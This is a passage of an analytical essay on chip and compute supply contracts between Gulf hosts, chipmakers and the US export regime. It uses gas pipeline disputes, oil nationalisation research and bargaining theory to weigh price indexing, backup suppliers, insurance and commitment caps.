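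Compute agreements also need separate minimum payments for buildings and chips, much as LNG prices have one part for the plant and another for fuel. A tenant could commit to paying for the building and its power supply for 15 years, and for each generation of chips for five. If a single five-year commitment covered both, the host would have to renegotiate the rent on the building when most of its useful life remained.

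### Price per unit of performance

Computing power usually gets cheaper, so a level price tempts the seller to renege early in a contract and the buyer to renege later. Suppose a fixed amount of performance costs 100 in the first year and the market price then falls by 30% a year. Over five years, a level price of about 55 would bring in the same total as charging the market price each year.

| Year | Market price | Level price | Who would prefer the market |
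|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | Seller |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | Seller |
| 3 | 49 | 55 | Buyer |
| 4 | 34 | 55 | Buyer |
| 5 | 24 | 55 | Buyer |

The seller gives up about 59 in the first two years and recovers it in the last three. The buyer could therefore gain that amount by leaving after the second year. If the contract price followed the falling market price, neither side would gain by leaving.

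A price schedule written in advance depends on a forecast, and the rise in rents for older chips in 2026 shows how easily it could be wrong. The price could instead follow a published rental index. A large buyer or seller can easily influence an index based on few trades, so an average of several indices would be safer.

Lenders will still want a minimum price. The parties could let the price follow the index between a floor that covers the provider's debt payments and a ceiling that the customer can afford. If the index moved beyond those limits, one side would again gain by leaving, so the limits should be wide enough that the index seldom reaches them. The contract can pass electricity costs through separately, as Shell's formula does with gas. This makes it harder for a host to disguise a rent increase as a rise in the price of power.

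### Newer chips

A contract for a particular chip can be out of date before delivery. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 chips, and then a new model appears that is 3.5 times as fast and costs twice as much. About 286 of the new chips would do the same work for the price of 571 old ones, a saving of 43%. The seller keeps that saving if it owes a set level of performance at a fixed total price and can choose the model, but the buyer keeps it if the contract allows the buyer to switch models and pay the list price.

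Either arrangement can work if the parties agree on it in advance. If the contract mentions only the old chip model, each side needs the other's consent to switch and can demand most of the saving in exchange for its own consent. This matters most to a host that has already built its data hall, because the seller can offer it a choice between outdated chips and an expensive upgrade.

The contract should also define performance by naming the tests and the kind of work. A chip that is much faster at answering users' requests may be only slightly faster at training models, so a seller could otherwise choose the test on which its product does best. The contract should allow a substitution only if the new racks fit the hall's power and cooling and the export licence covers them. If a substitution requires a new licence, the host should be able to insist on the original chips.

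### Priority in a shortage

In a shortage, other buyers may offer the seller far more than the contract price. Suppose a chipmaker has promised a host a batch of chips for 100 and another buyer offers 160. If the contract limits damages to 20, the chipmaker gains 40 by selling to the other buyer instead. It gains nothing if the contract requires it to hand over everything it earns above the contract price.

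Sometimes both sides would benefit from the diversion. If the batch is worth 130 to the host, the host would lose 30 by giving it up, while the chipmaker would earn an extra 60. Any payment from the chipmaker to the host between 30 and 60 would leave both better off. The contract should let the chipmaker ask the host to release a batch, but not divert it without the host's consent. A host would probably agree to this more readily than a hospital or a ministry whose services run on the chips.

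If the chipmaker cannot make enough chips for everyone, the contract needs a rule for sharing them. A common rule in supply contracts gives each long-term customer the same percentage of its order. If output reaches only 70% of what the chipmaker has promised, each customer gets 70% of its order, and the chipmaker sells nothing to anyone else until it has made up the shortfall. The host needs a right to inspect the chipmaker's delivery records, because otherwise it cannot tell whether there is a real shortage or the chipmaker has sold the chips to someone else at a higher profit.

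If the exporting state orders a chipmaker to serve domestic customers first, as the United States already requires for sales to China, the order will override the chipmaker's contract with the host. Handing over the profit from the diverted chips would still compensate the host and remove any reason for the chipmaker to lobby for such an order.

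## Preparing for a supply cut-off: evidence from gas pipelines

A buyer that wins damages usually gets them years after the seller stopped delivering. To keep running in the meantime, it needs another delivery route, another supplier or reserves, arranged before the cut-off. Gas importers have made such arrangements for decades, some much better than others.

### A second route that nobody uses

Around 2001, Russian gas reached north-western Europe through Ukraine and Belarus. *Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) estimates how the three countries would divide the profit. Russia and Ukraine could earn 92% of the three-country total without Belarus, while Russia and Belarus could earn only 51% without Ukraine, which had the larger pipelines. Russia could sell nothing alone, and neither transit country had gas to sell without Russia.

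Hubert and Ikonnikova divide the profit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. Ukraine adds 92 in the one order where it joins second, right after Russia, 49 in each of the two orders where it joins last, and nothing in the three where it joins before Russia. It therefore receives the average of these amounts, about 32.

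Suppose that Russia could build Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany. It would cost far more than using the existing pipelines, but it would let Russia earn 57 on its own, or 72 together with Belarus. Ukraine then adds only 35 when it joins right after Russia and 28 when it joins last, so its average contribution falls to 15.

| Russia's options | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
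| No Nord Stream | 57 | 32 | 11 |
| Nord Stream available at once | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Nord Stream available after four years | 73 | 20 | 7 |

Nobody builds Nord Stream in this example, because the old pipelines can carry all the gas more cheaply. Russia still gains 23 points just from being able to build it. At the 10% annual discount rate in the last row, a slow alternative is worth less, and it would be worth even less to an impatient government.

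An alternative also loses much of its value if it needs somebody else's consent. Russia planned a pipeline around Ukraine through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia, but in the full model this option alone would raise its share only from 57 to 59. Hubert and Cobanli's wider version of the model covers Nabucco, a proposed pipeline to bring Middle Eastern and Central Asian gas to Europe. Nabucco could have greatly weakened Russia, but most of the benefit would have gone to Turkey and almost none to the European Union.

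The full model, with a four-year delay, gives Ukraine 17% and Belarus 6.5%. Hubert and Ikonnikova's best estimates from the agreements of 2001 and 2002 are 17% to 22% for Ukraine and about 6% for Belarus. The model fits these estimates well, though they admit that the estimates took as much judgement as the model did. Russia also seems to have benefited somewhat from the planned route around Ukraine without building it. It recruited European companies to make the plan credible, then shelved it soon after Ukraine signed.

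### Russia and Ukraine, 2006 and 2009

Soviet planners built the pipelines through Ukraine when Russia and Ukraine were part of the same country. After 1991, about 80% of Russia's gas exports to Europe still crossed Ukraine, whose factories and heating systems ran largely on Russian gas. Each country could make the other's sunk investments useless.

On 1 January 2006 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, stopped supplying Ukraine in a dispute over the price. Ukraine took gas meant for Europe, and Gazprom backed down within days, although the price roughly doubled to $95 per thousand cubic metres. Stern (2006) argued that Gazprom had strong reasons to keep supplying Europe. The company would earn about $37 billion there that year, selling gas at more than five times the Russian price under contracts that arbitrators could enforce.

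In January 2009, Russian gas stopped flowing to Europe through Ukraine for 13 days. Pirani, Stern and Yafimava (2009), in *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009*, trace the cut-off to a supply contract that expired on 31 December 2008 and had not been replaced. Gazprom said that a separate transit contract still protected Europe's gas. But the two sides disagreed about who had to provide the fuel for the pumping stations, and Gazprom accused Ukraine of stealing 65 million cubic metres in four days, out of a flow that normally reached up to 300 million a day. On 7 January the flow stopped completely, and each side blamed the other.

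Gazprom lost about $100 million a day in sales, about $1.3 billion in total, and Russia and Ukraine both damaged their reputations. Pirani and colleagues called Russia's decision to cut deliveries commercially irrational and thought anger at Ukraine might explain it. A test based only on Gazprom's finances would have wrongly predicted that deliveries would continue.

How much an importer suffered depended on what it had already built.

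| Country | Size of the cut | Other gas routes | Gas in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | 100% | None | None |
| Bulgaria | 100% | None | 2–3 days, covering 35% of demand |
| Slovakia | 97% | None | Several weeks, covering 76% of demand |
| Czech Republic | 71% | Norway, and a pipeline through Germany | 40 days |
| Hungary | 45% | Slightly more from Norway | 45 days |

In parts of the Balkans people could not heat their homes, while north-western Europe was barely affected. Some of the missing preparation would have been cheap. For example, Bulgaria borders Turkey, which had gas, but the pipeline between them could not run in reverse to supply Bulgaria.

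Ukraine had prepared well for a cut-off. It reversed the flow in its own network to carry gas from storage sites in the west to cities in the east, and Pirani and colleagues doubt its engineers could have improvised this. This protected Ukrainians, but it also reduced the pressure on Ukraine to settle, and the resulting delay harmed the Balkans.

### Argentina and Chile, 2004

In the 1990s investors sank about $2 billion into pipelines between Argentina and its neighbours (Navajas, 2008, *Infrastructure integration and incomplete contracts*). Chilean companies built power stations and converted factories to use the gas. Then Argentina's economy collapsed, and in January 2002 its government froze domestic gas prices. Cheap gas encouraged Argentines to use more and gave producers little reason to look for it. In March 2004 the government ordered cuts to exports so that domestic customers would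 come first (MercoPress, 2004). By May the cuts had reached 8.4 million cubic metres a day, a third of Chile's supply from Argentina. MercoPress (2004) called this the largest reduction since the crisis began.

A 1995 agreement between Argentina and Chile allowed gas export permits only as long as exports did not affect Argentina's own supply (Huneeus 2007, *Argentina y Chile*). The companies had signed long-term contracts even though the permits gave much weaker guarantees. When the gas stopped, Argentine producers claimed force majeure and some Chilean buyers went to court. A Chinese buyer with a long-term chip contract would be in the same position under the US rule that chip sales to China must not delay American orders.

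Argentina mainly wanted to keep its gas rather than get better terms, though it also imposed new export taxes. By 2006, the four largest pipelines to Chile were running at about a third of capacity. Chile's state energy company led a $450 million project to import LNG instead, according to IJGlobal's *Ration tickets*. Argentina did not reopen pipeline exports for more than a decade (Argus Media's *Argentina gas producers line up to resume exports*). Even then, it could not offer firm supply all year.

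Chile may have been right to buy the gas. Huneeus cites an estimate that the gas saved the country about $2 billion between 1998 and 2003. Chile could have spent part of that on an LNG terminal before it needed one.

### Russia's cuts of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Gazprom delivered what its long-term contracts required but sold Europe little extra gas, and left the storage sites it controlled there unusually empty. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles, and Gazprom cut off several buyers that refused. Flows through Nord Stream fell from mid-June and stopped by the end of August, according to *The Uniper Gazprom Arbitration Ruling* (2024).

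The German company Uniper had bought about half of its gas from Russia, AP reports. It had to replace that gas at crisis prices, and the German government nationalised the company at the end of the year. Uniper had also helped to finance a second Baltic pipeline, Nord Stream 2, and owned a stake in a Russian power company. It wrote off both investments (Tank Storage). Bypassing Ukraine protected Germany from trouble there, but the gas still came from Gazprom.

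Gazprom pleaded force majeure. In November 2022, one tribunal accepted that plea in a case the Finnish company Gasum brought over the rouble demand, but in June 2024 another tribunal awarded Uniper damages.

High prices cushioned Gazprom at first. But in 2023 it reported an annual loss of about $7 billion, its first in more than 20 years. By then it had lost most of a market it had spent half a century building.

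### A relationship that lasted

Russian gas also crossed Slovakia and the Czech Republic, where transit never became an issue in the two decades after the Soviet collapse. Hubert and Ikonnikova note that both countries privatised their pipelines and sold them to Western gas importers, and that both constitutions protected the buyers' property rights. The new owners wanted the gas to arrive, so they had little reason to block it to get a higher fee. Ukraine kept its pipelines in an opaque state monopoly and bargained over them almost every year.

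Ownership may not be the full explanation, since both countries were also preparing to join the European Union. The arrangement did not survive the war. The Czech pipeline company NET4GAS has since taken Gazprom's export arm to arbitration three times. The latest tribunal upheld 96% of the amount claimed, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *NET4GAS v Gazprom Export* (2026).

### What the awards brought in

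Winning has been much easier than collecting.

| Winner and year | Award | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Naftogaz, 2018 | $4.63 billion from Gazprom | Collected in full |
| Naftogaz, 2023 | $5 billion from Russia, for assets in Crimea | Austrian courts authorised the seizure of €120 million of assets |
| Uniper, 2024 | More than €13 billion from Gazprom | Uniper could end its contracts but expected little money |
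| Naftogaz, 2025 | $1.4 billion from Gazprom | A court in Kazakhstan recognised the award in May 2026 |

Naftogaz, Ukraine's state gas company, won the first award under the transit contract that ended the 2009 crisis. Gazprom had promised to send at least 110 billion cubic metres of gas a year through Ukraine, but sent less after it opened Nord Stream. Naftogaz received $2.1 billion of the award in gas and pursued the rest through courts in at least five countries, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Naftogaz starts process of recovering debts from Gazprom in Luxembourg*. Gazprom paid the remainder, $2.9 billion with interest, in December 2019. At the time, the transit contract was about to expire, American sanctions had just halted work on Nord Stream 2, and Gazprom needed a new agreement with Ukraine.

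After 2022 Russia no longer wanted anything that Naftogaz could withhold. The Crimea award has led to proceedings in ten countries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Naftogaz wins $1.4 billion Gazprom case* (2026), but the assets authorised for seizure in Austria cover less than 3% of it. Switzerland's highest court upheld the $1.4 billion award, making it final. The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Court Clears Path for Naftogaz to Pursue Gazprom Assets* (2026) reports that the judgment in Kazakhstan could let Naftogaz pursue Gazprom's assets there.

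Uniper's chief executive agreed that large payments were unlikely. A court in St Petersburg had already threatened to fine the company €14.3 billion if it continued the case, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Uniper Wins 14 Billion Arbitration Ruling Against Gazprom*. Uniper still benefited from the right to end its contracts, because it no longer had to worry that Gazprom might resume deliveries and hold it to them.

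In November 2024 the Austrian company OMV won €230 million from Gazprom over missed deliveries in Germany. It recovered the money more quickly by deducting it from what it owed Gazprom for gas in Austria, and Gazprom stopped supplying OMV within days. A compute buyer can protect itself by paying in arrears and reserving the right to deduct any award, but it should expect the relationship to end if it makes the deduction.

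### Insurers and lenders

Political-risk insurance compensates investors for losses that governments cause, for example by seizing their property. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, also covers breach of contract by a government, but usually only after the investor has won an award that the government refuses to pay or has been blocked from arbitration. Naftogaz would have benefited greatly from such cover.

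MIGA asks the host government to approve each policy. The government then knows that a breach would put it in dispute with an institution whose money and goodwill it may want. Private insurers, by contrast, usually require the investor to keep the policy secret, so that the government does not feel free to default at the insurer's expense.

Insurance can also weaken a threat. In the earlier example, the host stood to lose 7 if the exporting state stopped issuing licences. With a policy that paid 5, the host would refuse any demand above 2. The exporting state would forfeit 4 by breaking the agreement, so it would no longer gain from making the demand.

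Buying that policy would be difficult. MIGA insures investments in developing countries but does not cover decisions made by the US government. Private insurers cover cancelled export licences, but usually for only a few years and for modest sums. MIGA issued about $8 billion of guarantees in its 2024 financial year, while the racks for a single gigawatt cost about $32 billion on Bernstein's June estimate. Insurance suits the buildings, or one stage of construction, better than a whole campus. An insurer would also refuse to pay if the host had caused the revocation by letting chips leak.

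Lenders can help deter a breach. If American banks finance a Gulf campus, revoking its licences would hurt those banks, which would complain to Congress. But the gas record suggests this deterrent is limited. Argentina's government cut gas exports to Chile even though YPF and other Argentine companies owned parts of the pipelines, along with American, Canadian and French investors. Lenders are probably more useful before construction, when they can refuse to release money until the host has a backup.

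### A second source of compute

The choice of backup depends on who might stop performing.

| Possible cut-off | A backup that helps | One that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia raises its price or delivers late | AMD's chips | A second site full of Nvidia chips |
| The host state shuts the site or taxes it heavily | A site in another country | AMD's chips in the same hall |
| The exporting state stops licensing | Chips outside American control | AMD's chips, or another host that needs the same licences |

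For a host worried about a US cut-off, the closest equivalent to Nord Stream is a Chinese supplier, but its output would be limited. Press reports in September 2025 said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Each does roughly a third as many calculations per second as Nvidia's GB300, so that output would match about 200,000 GB300s. The comparable figure for the UAE alone is up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Newer Huawei models may have raised the total somewhat, but Chinese customers also want those chips.

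In late 2026 a Gulf host could therefore plan on Chinese chips for some government services, but hardly for a gigawatt campus. It should count only chips with a signed delivery date, and discount even those until it has run its own software on them. Code written for Nvidia's chips often needs substantial work before it runs well on others. Maintaining a second version of the code for other chips serves the same purpose as a pipeline that can run in reverse. It costs little compared with a hall full of chips, and a team that starts adapting the code only after the cut-off will be months late.

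A cloud firm can spread its work over several countries, but it then needs spare capacity to absorb the loss of a site. The table assumes sites of equal size, one gigawatt of work and Bernstein's June estimate of $47.3 billion per gigawatt.

| Number of sites | Spare capacity needed to replace one | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | $47 billion |
| 3 | 50% | $24 billion |
| 5 | 25% | $12 billion |

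Few firms would leave $12 billion of equipment idle. They can use it for work that can wait, such as research experiments, and stop that work in an emergency. Gas companies similarly give industrial customers a discount for accepting interruptions. A firm that protects only its most urgent services needs far less spare capacity than the table shows.

Minimum purchase commitments to one supplier can make a backup supplier unaffordable. In 2009 European companies were committed to importing 180 to 200 billion cubic metres of gas a year from Gazprom, mostly until after 2025. Pirani and colleagues warned that, as demand fell in the recession, these companies would struggle to justify buying more gas elsewhere just for security. A host that wants a second chip supplier should keep its minimum purchases from Nvidia low enough that it can afford to buy from both.

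### When a backup looks disloyal

Washington may see a Chinese backup as preparation for a breach. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export rules. A host that installed these chips in case it lost its American export licences could lose the licences for doing so.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the exporting state cuts the host off. Over ten years that gives a 40% chance, and with 7 at risk the host's expected loss is 2.8. In the earlier example, a Chinese alternative reduced the amount at risk to 4, which would reduce the expected loss to 1.6. If the backup costs 0.5, it is worth buying unless it makes Washington suspicious enough to raise the yearly risk above about 8%. The host would also lose future deliveries in a cut-off, so it should tolerate an even smaller increase.

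A data hall whose power and cooling suit several makers' chips leaves the host free to choose its supplier, unlike an installed Chinese cluster. As with Nord Stream in the model, the host gains some bargaining power just from being able to switch. The host could tell the exporting state about the design before signing and agree in writing to buy controlled alternatives only if licensed deliveries stop for, say, six months without a proven breach. The exporting state would then know what would trigger the switch and could prevent it by continuing to deliver.

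## Testing the deal against a rise in AI's strategic value

The examples so far have kept the stakes constant. But a chip agreement signed in 2026 may run well into the 2030s, and AI could become much more valuable in that time. A rise in value can strengthen the agreement or break it, depending on whether it adds more to the benefit of cooperating or to the gain from a breach.

### Growth in the benefit and the breach gain

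In the earlier examples, the exporting state gained 6 from breaking the deal and 1 a year from keeping it. With a discount factor of 0.8, its future benefits were worth 4, so it broke the deal.

Suppose the benefit and the breach gain both grow by 10% a year. Next year's benefit is then 1.1, which is worth 0.88 today, and the following year's is worth 0.88². All future benefits together are worth 0.88/(1 − 0.88), or about 7.3, today. This exceeds the breach gain of 6, so the deal holds. It also holds in later years, because both sides of the comparison grow at the same rate.

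| What changes | Discount factor | Breach gain | Future benefit | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Both grow 10% a year | 0.8 | 6 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Only the breach gain grows 10% a year | 0.9 | 9.7 after five years | 9 | Fails in year five |
| 10% yearly chance that the party no longer needs its partner | 0.9 | 6 | 4.3 | No |

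If the gain from breaking the deal grows but the value of keeping it does not, even a patient party becomes unreliable. From year five, it would gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it for good. It might wait longer if its partner were sure to stay, because the gain from breaking the deal is still rising. But a partner that expects a breach will want to withdraw before year five. If the party expects that withdrawal, it has little reason to wait and may break the deal earlier.

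In the last row, the party may find a substitute for what its partner supplies, which would end its benefit from the deal. A 10% yearly chance of this lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. The deal would hold at a yearly chance of up to about 5%.

The second row depends on growth continuing. With seven years of growth left, the future is worth slightly less than six times the current yearly benefit, and the deal fails. If both sides know when growth will level off, they can foresee that failure, which may cause the deal to fail earlier.

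A rise in AI's value probably affects the two governments differently. The host could gain more by misusing the chips it has, but it also has more to gain from the chips it has yet to receive, so its gain from breaking the deal and its benefit from keeping it tend to rise together. The exporting state gains more from breaking the deal when American firms want the same chips, or when the host would pay more to save its campus. Its benefit from keeping the deal may not rise as much, because a fixed-dollar investment pledge is worth no more when chips become scarce. But if a shortage of electricity limits AI in the United States, the host's power and sites become more valuable too.

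### The obsolescing bargain

Vernon's obsolescing bargain, from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), is the best-known account of a deal that weakens as the project succeeds. Before a foreign company invests in a mine, for example, it can go elsewhere, and the host government offers generous terms because nobody knows whether the project will work. Once the mine is producing, that risk has gone and the company cannot take the mine away. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages, after which the government imposes more conditions.

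In a chip agreement, both the American cloud firm in the Gulf and the host state face the hold-up risk that Vernon's mining company faced. The firm is vulnerable to the host state, and the host state is vulnerable to Washington because it sinks money into a campus that needs US licences.

Vernon's pattern is less reliable outside mining and oil. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Stephen Kobrin examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power explained how governments treated the companies, but it did not inherently shift towards the governments as it did in mining and oil. One likely reason is that a factory needs new designs and technology from its parent, whereas a mine keeps producing ore without them. A campus that needs new chips every five years is more like the factory.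 This dependence gives the host government good reason to treat the cloud firm well, but it also leaves Washington with less reason to treat the host well.

### When governments nationalised oil

Oil is a useful test case because its price is public and seizures are hard to hide. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

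An earlier version of the study, which the researchers summarised for VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs, and they almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The analysis allowed for the long-term trend in prices and compared each country with itself over time. It found that a country was more likely to seize oil companies when its institutions were weaker.

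A government could keep an efficient operator in place by taxing the company more when prices rise. Guriev and colleagues reply that the company would have to trust the government to stop at the agreed rate. At a very high price, the government may gain more by breaking that promise immediately than it expects to gain from all later cooperation.

Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, used a commercial tax simulator to calculate what governments would receive at different oil prices under 2,468 contracts in 38 countries. Despite complicated combinations of royalties, bonuses and profit taxes, nearly all the contracts gave the government a roughly constant share of each extra dollar. In Algeria, that share was about 55 cents when oil cost $60 a barrel and 57 cents at $100. If the price rose by that $40, the company would keep about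 $18 more per barrel, and the government would have that much more to gain by seizing the field.

According to their model, even the best contract may end in a seizure, because the company doesn't know how much political harm a seizure would do to the government. Suppose a field is worth 10 in a year of high prices. The harm to the government from seizing it would be equivalent to losing 8 in nine such years out of ten, but only 3 in the tenth. To prevent every seizure, the company would have to pay the government 7 each time. If it pays 2 instead, it loses the whole 10 one time in ten, and its payments and losses together average 2.8. Ignoring what it loses in later years, the company does better by accepting the risk. A chip agreement that breaks down may therefore still have been well designed.

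Stroebel and van Benthem then tested what predicts seizures, using 2,641 yearly observations of countries that produced oil or gas. For each factor, the table shows the change associated with a rise of one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference from the average.

| Factor | Change in the yearly chance of seizure |
|---|---|
| Oil price | +0.84 percentage points |
| Past oil and gas production, a proxy for the country's own expertise | +0.79 points |
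| Legal and political limits on the government | −0.45 points, not statistically significant |
| An alternative score for the safety of investments | About −0.7 points |

A government that can run the field itself needs the company less. This effect of expertise matters for chips because it resembles the last row of the growth table.

Stroebel and van Benthem corrected for the many countries in Guriev and colleagues' study that produced no oil, but they took most of their list of seizures from that study, so the two are not independent. Counts also vary with the definition of nationalisation, and Mahdavi (2014) finds only 45 cases since the 1930s. The studies show only correlations, which depend heavily on data from the 1970s.

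British, French and American military power also receded in that decade of high prices. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) describes how that power had once made seizure seem impossible. As it declined, seizure became a realistic option for countries with weak institutions. In those countries, investment, production and tax payments came about two years later than in countries with strong ones. This delay fits Thomas and Worrall's theory of gradual investment.

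The findings on institutions are harder to apply to the United States. The usual index measures limits on a country's leaders in general, and the United States has long scored well on it. Export licensing is an exception to those limits, since BIS can revoke a licence without notice and courts seldom intervene. A foreign buyer may therefore face more risk than the country's score suggests.

### Deals that fail because power is shifting

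An expected change in power can break an agreement before the change happens. James Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even though both sides know all the facts and war would leave both worse off.

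In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, fast shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Suppose a chip agreement creates a joint gain of 10 a year, starting now. At a discount factor of 0.9, the stream is worth 100. The host could secure 60 by breaking the agreement today and taking its site and chips to a rival bloc, which would leave the exporting state with 20. The two would then have 80 between them, compared with 100 if they cooperated.

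But both expect the exporting state to pull far ahead in AI within a year, after which the host's threat would be worth only 20. The exporting state can give the host all 10 of this year's gain and promise it a generous share later, but next year it would have no reason to give more than 20, which is worth 18 today. The host can therefore expect at most 28 from staying, compared with 60 from leaving, so it leaves. If the value of its threat were going to fall only to 56, the same offer would be worth just over 60 and the host would stay.

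Chips make the problem worse because they are both what the parties are bargaining over and a source of future power. Fearon discusses a similar case from 1939, when Stalin demanded small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. For the same reason, an exporting state may hesitate to ship chips that would help a host build its own AI industry, even if the present terms are good.

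A decisive AI lead would resemble a final period. If one state's AI became so superior that the state no longer needed foreign sites, money or goodwill, the prospect of future cooperation would stop restraining it. The delivery before that point would be like a known last tranche, and cooperation on earlier tranches could unravel too. Nobody knows the date, so the prospect of such a lead works like the yearly chance in the growth table. Behavior depends on what officials believe, so a government that wrongly expected a decisive lead within a few years would act as though its partners were about to become useless.

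That expectation could also be wrong because advanced AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and hardware, so a state leading in AI might want more foreign capacity rather than less. It would also still have other business with its partners, such as oil and military bases in the Gulf.

### Signs of temptation in Washington

Chip scarcity raises the exporting state's gain from breach because domestic companies compete for every chip it licenses for export. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Faisal recounts that Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and that Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill. A month later, BIS adopted a regulation applying much the same principle to sales to China. Neither measure covered the Gulf, but they show that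 domestic priority has support in both Congress and the Commerce Department.

The bills that Congress was considering in late 2026 are broader. Senator Jim Banks had the AI Overwatch Act added to the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing soon called the plan to include it and two other measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Faisal describes the main terms of all three measures.

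| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on a Gulf host |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, and let Congress block certain other licences | Fewer possible tenants, and perhaps a second body to satisfy |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips | Fewer disputes about smuggling, but more American oversight |
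| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron | A weaker Chinese alternative to Nvidia |

The MATCH Act could matter most for hold-up, although it is aimed at China. In the earlier example, a Chinese supplier cut the host's exposure to the exporting state from 7 to 4. If the Act prevents Chinese factories from getting the machines they need, the host loses much of that protection through no action of its own.

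The bills' supporters mainly want to keep chips from China, so the bills are poor evidence that Washington wants to pressure friendly hosts. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that the United States cannot expect to win the AI race while it protects loopholes that China can exploit. Meanwhile, the administration has been giving the UAE and Qatar more access to chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments and that their overall direction had not changed. The shortage may also be easing, since sellers reported unsold servers in late 2026.

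The legal means to hold up a host seem to be growing faster than any evident wish to use them. This still matters for a ten-year deal, because a later administration would inherit those means.

### The case for selling widely

Many opponents of tighter controls think the exporting state keeps its influence by selling more. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and software together, and warned that allies would otherwise turn to rivals. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) against attaching chip controls to the defence bill, warning that they would harm the American chip industry.

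The self-enforcement test supports part of this case, because each new customer that builds its services on American chips and software adds to what the exporting state would lose by acting unreliably. In the first example, the state's gain from breach exceeded its future benefit by 2. If cheating one host also made the state lose half its business with another host of the same size, it would lose another 2, which would give it just enough reason to honor the agreement.

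China's experience since the H20 restrictions gives the argument some support. Faisal reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. That was about 2% of its sales. A seller with so little business left in a country has little to threaten it with. But Beijing was promoting Chinese chips anyway, so fewer restrictions might only have delayed the loss.

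A drawback of wider sales, often missing from the argument, is that a host with several hundred thousand chips and experienced engineers needs the seller less, much as oil producers needed foreign companies less once they had learned the business. The seller keeps its influence only as long as its next generation of chips is clearly better than what the host already has or could buy elsewhere. Selling widely therefore works best when deliveries are spread over the life of the chips.

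### Comparing the remedies

If the terms adjust to the value of chips, the exporting state's benefit from the deal rises along with what it would gain by breaking it. The host's yearly payment or investment could follow an index of chip rents, so that the exporting state receives more when chips become scarce. The oil contracts show that a constant share may not be enough, because the amount left to the other side still grows with the price. A share that rises with the price protects the deal better. Angola's government, for example, took about 65 cents of an extra dollar when oil cost $60 and 76 cents when it cost $100.

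Stroebel and van Benthem suggest that such terms are rare because a high government share of extra profit discourages investment and encourages companies to move profits to other countries. Negotiators may also avoid raising the subject, because a government that asks for protection against its own temptation to go back on the deal reveals that it expects to be tempted. Chips add a further difficulty because their rental prices reflect only commercial value. A military breakthrough could make chips far more valuable to a government without changing the hourly price of an H100.

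Shorter commitments limit how far the terms can drift. In the growth table the deal failed in year five, so a review in year four that brought the breach gain back to 6 would come just in time. Argentina's shale industry is an encouraging precedent. The government seized control of the oil company YPF from Spain's Repsol in 2012, months after YPF had announced a large shale discovery. Yet major oil companies returned to invest in Argentina between 2013 and 2019, according to Rice University's *Shale oil investments may be protected from nationalization, experts say*. Shale wells decline quickly and need constant new drilling, so a government that seized them would soon have little left. Chips also age quickly, but the campus doesn't, so the agreement should limit in advance what each review can change.

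A cap on exposure directly limits the exporting state's gain from a breach. If the campus's value to the host rises by 10% a year, the host has to reduce the share at risk to about 62% after five years to keep that gain at 6. The host could do this by adding other tenants or making more halls suitable for other chips.

In *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, Engel and Fischer propose a different kind of cap for mines and oil fields. Companies bid the total revenue, in present value, that they are willing to accept, and the lowest bidder wins. High prices then make the winner reach that limit sooner, rather than earn a windfall that a government might want to seize. The paper opens with a speech in which Chile's president, Salvador Allende, defended deducting past profits above 12% a year from the compensation for nationalised copper mines. Chile had in effect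 imposed a cap afterwards, whereas the companies would have known the limit beforehand if it had been agreed. A cloud firm could agree to hand its site to the host after earning a fixed sum. But as the firm nears that sum, it has less to lose by neglecting the site or its security, so the host should hold back a deposit until the handover.

A growing hostage fills whatever gap remains. The table continues the case in which only the breach gain grows, with future benefits worth 9.

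| Year | Breach gain | Hostage needed |
|---|---|---|
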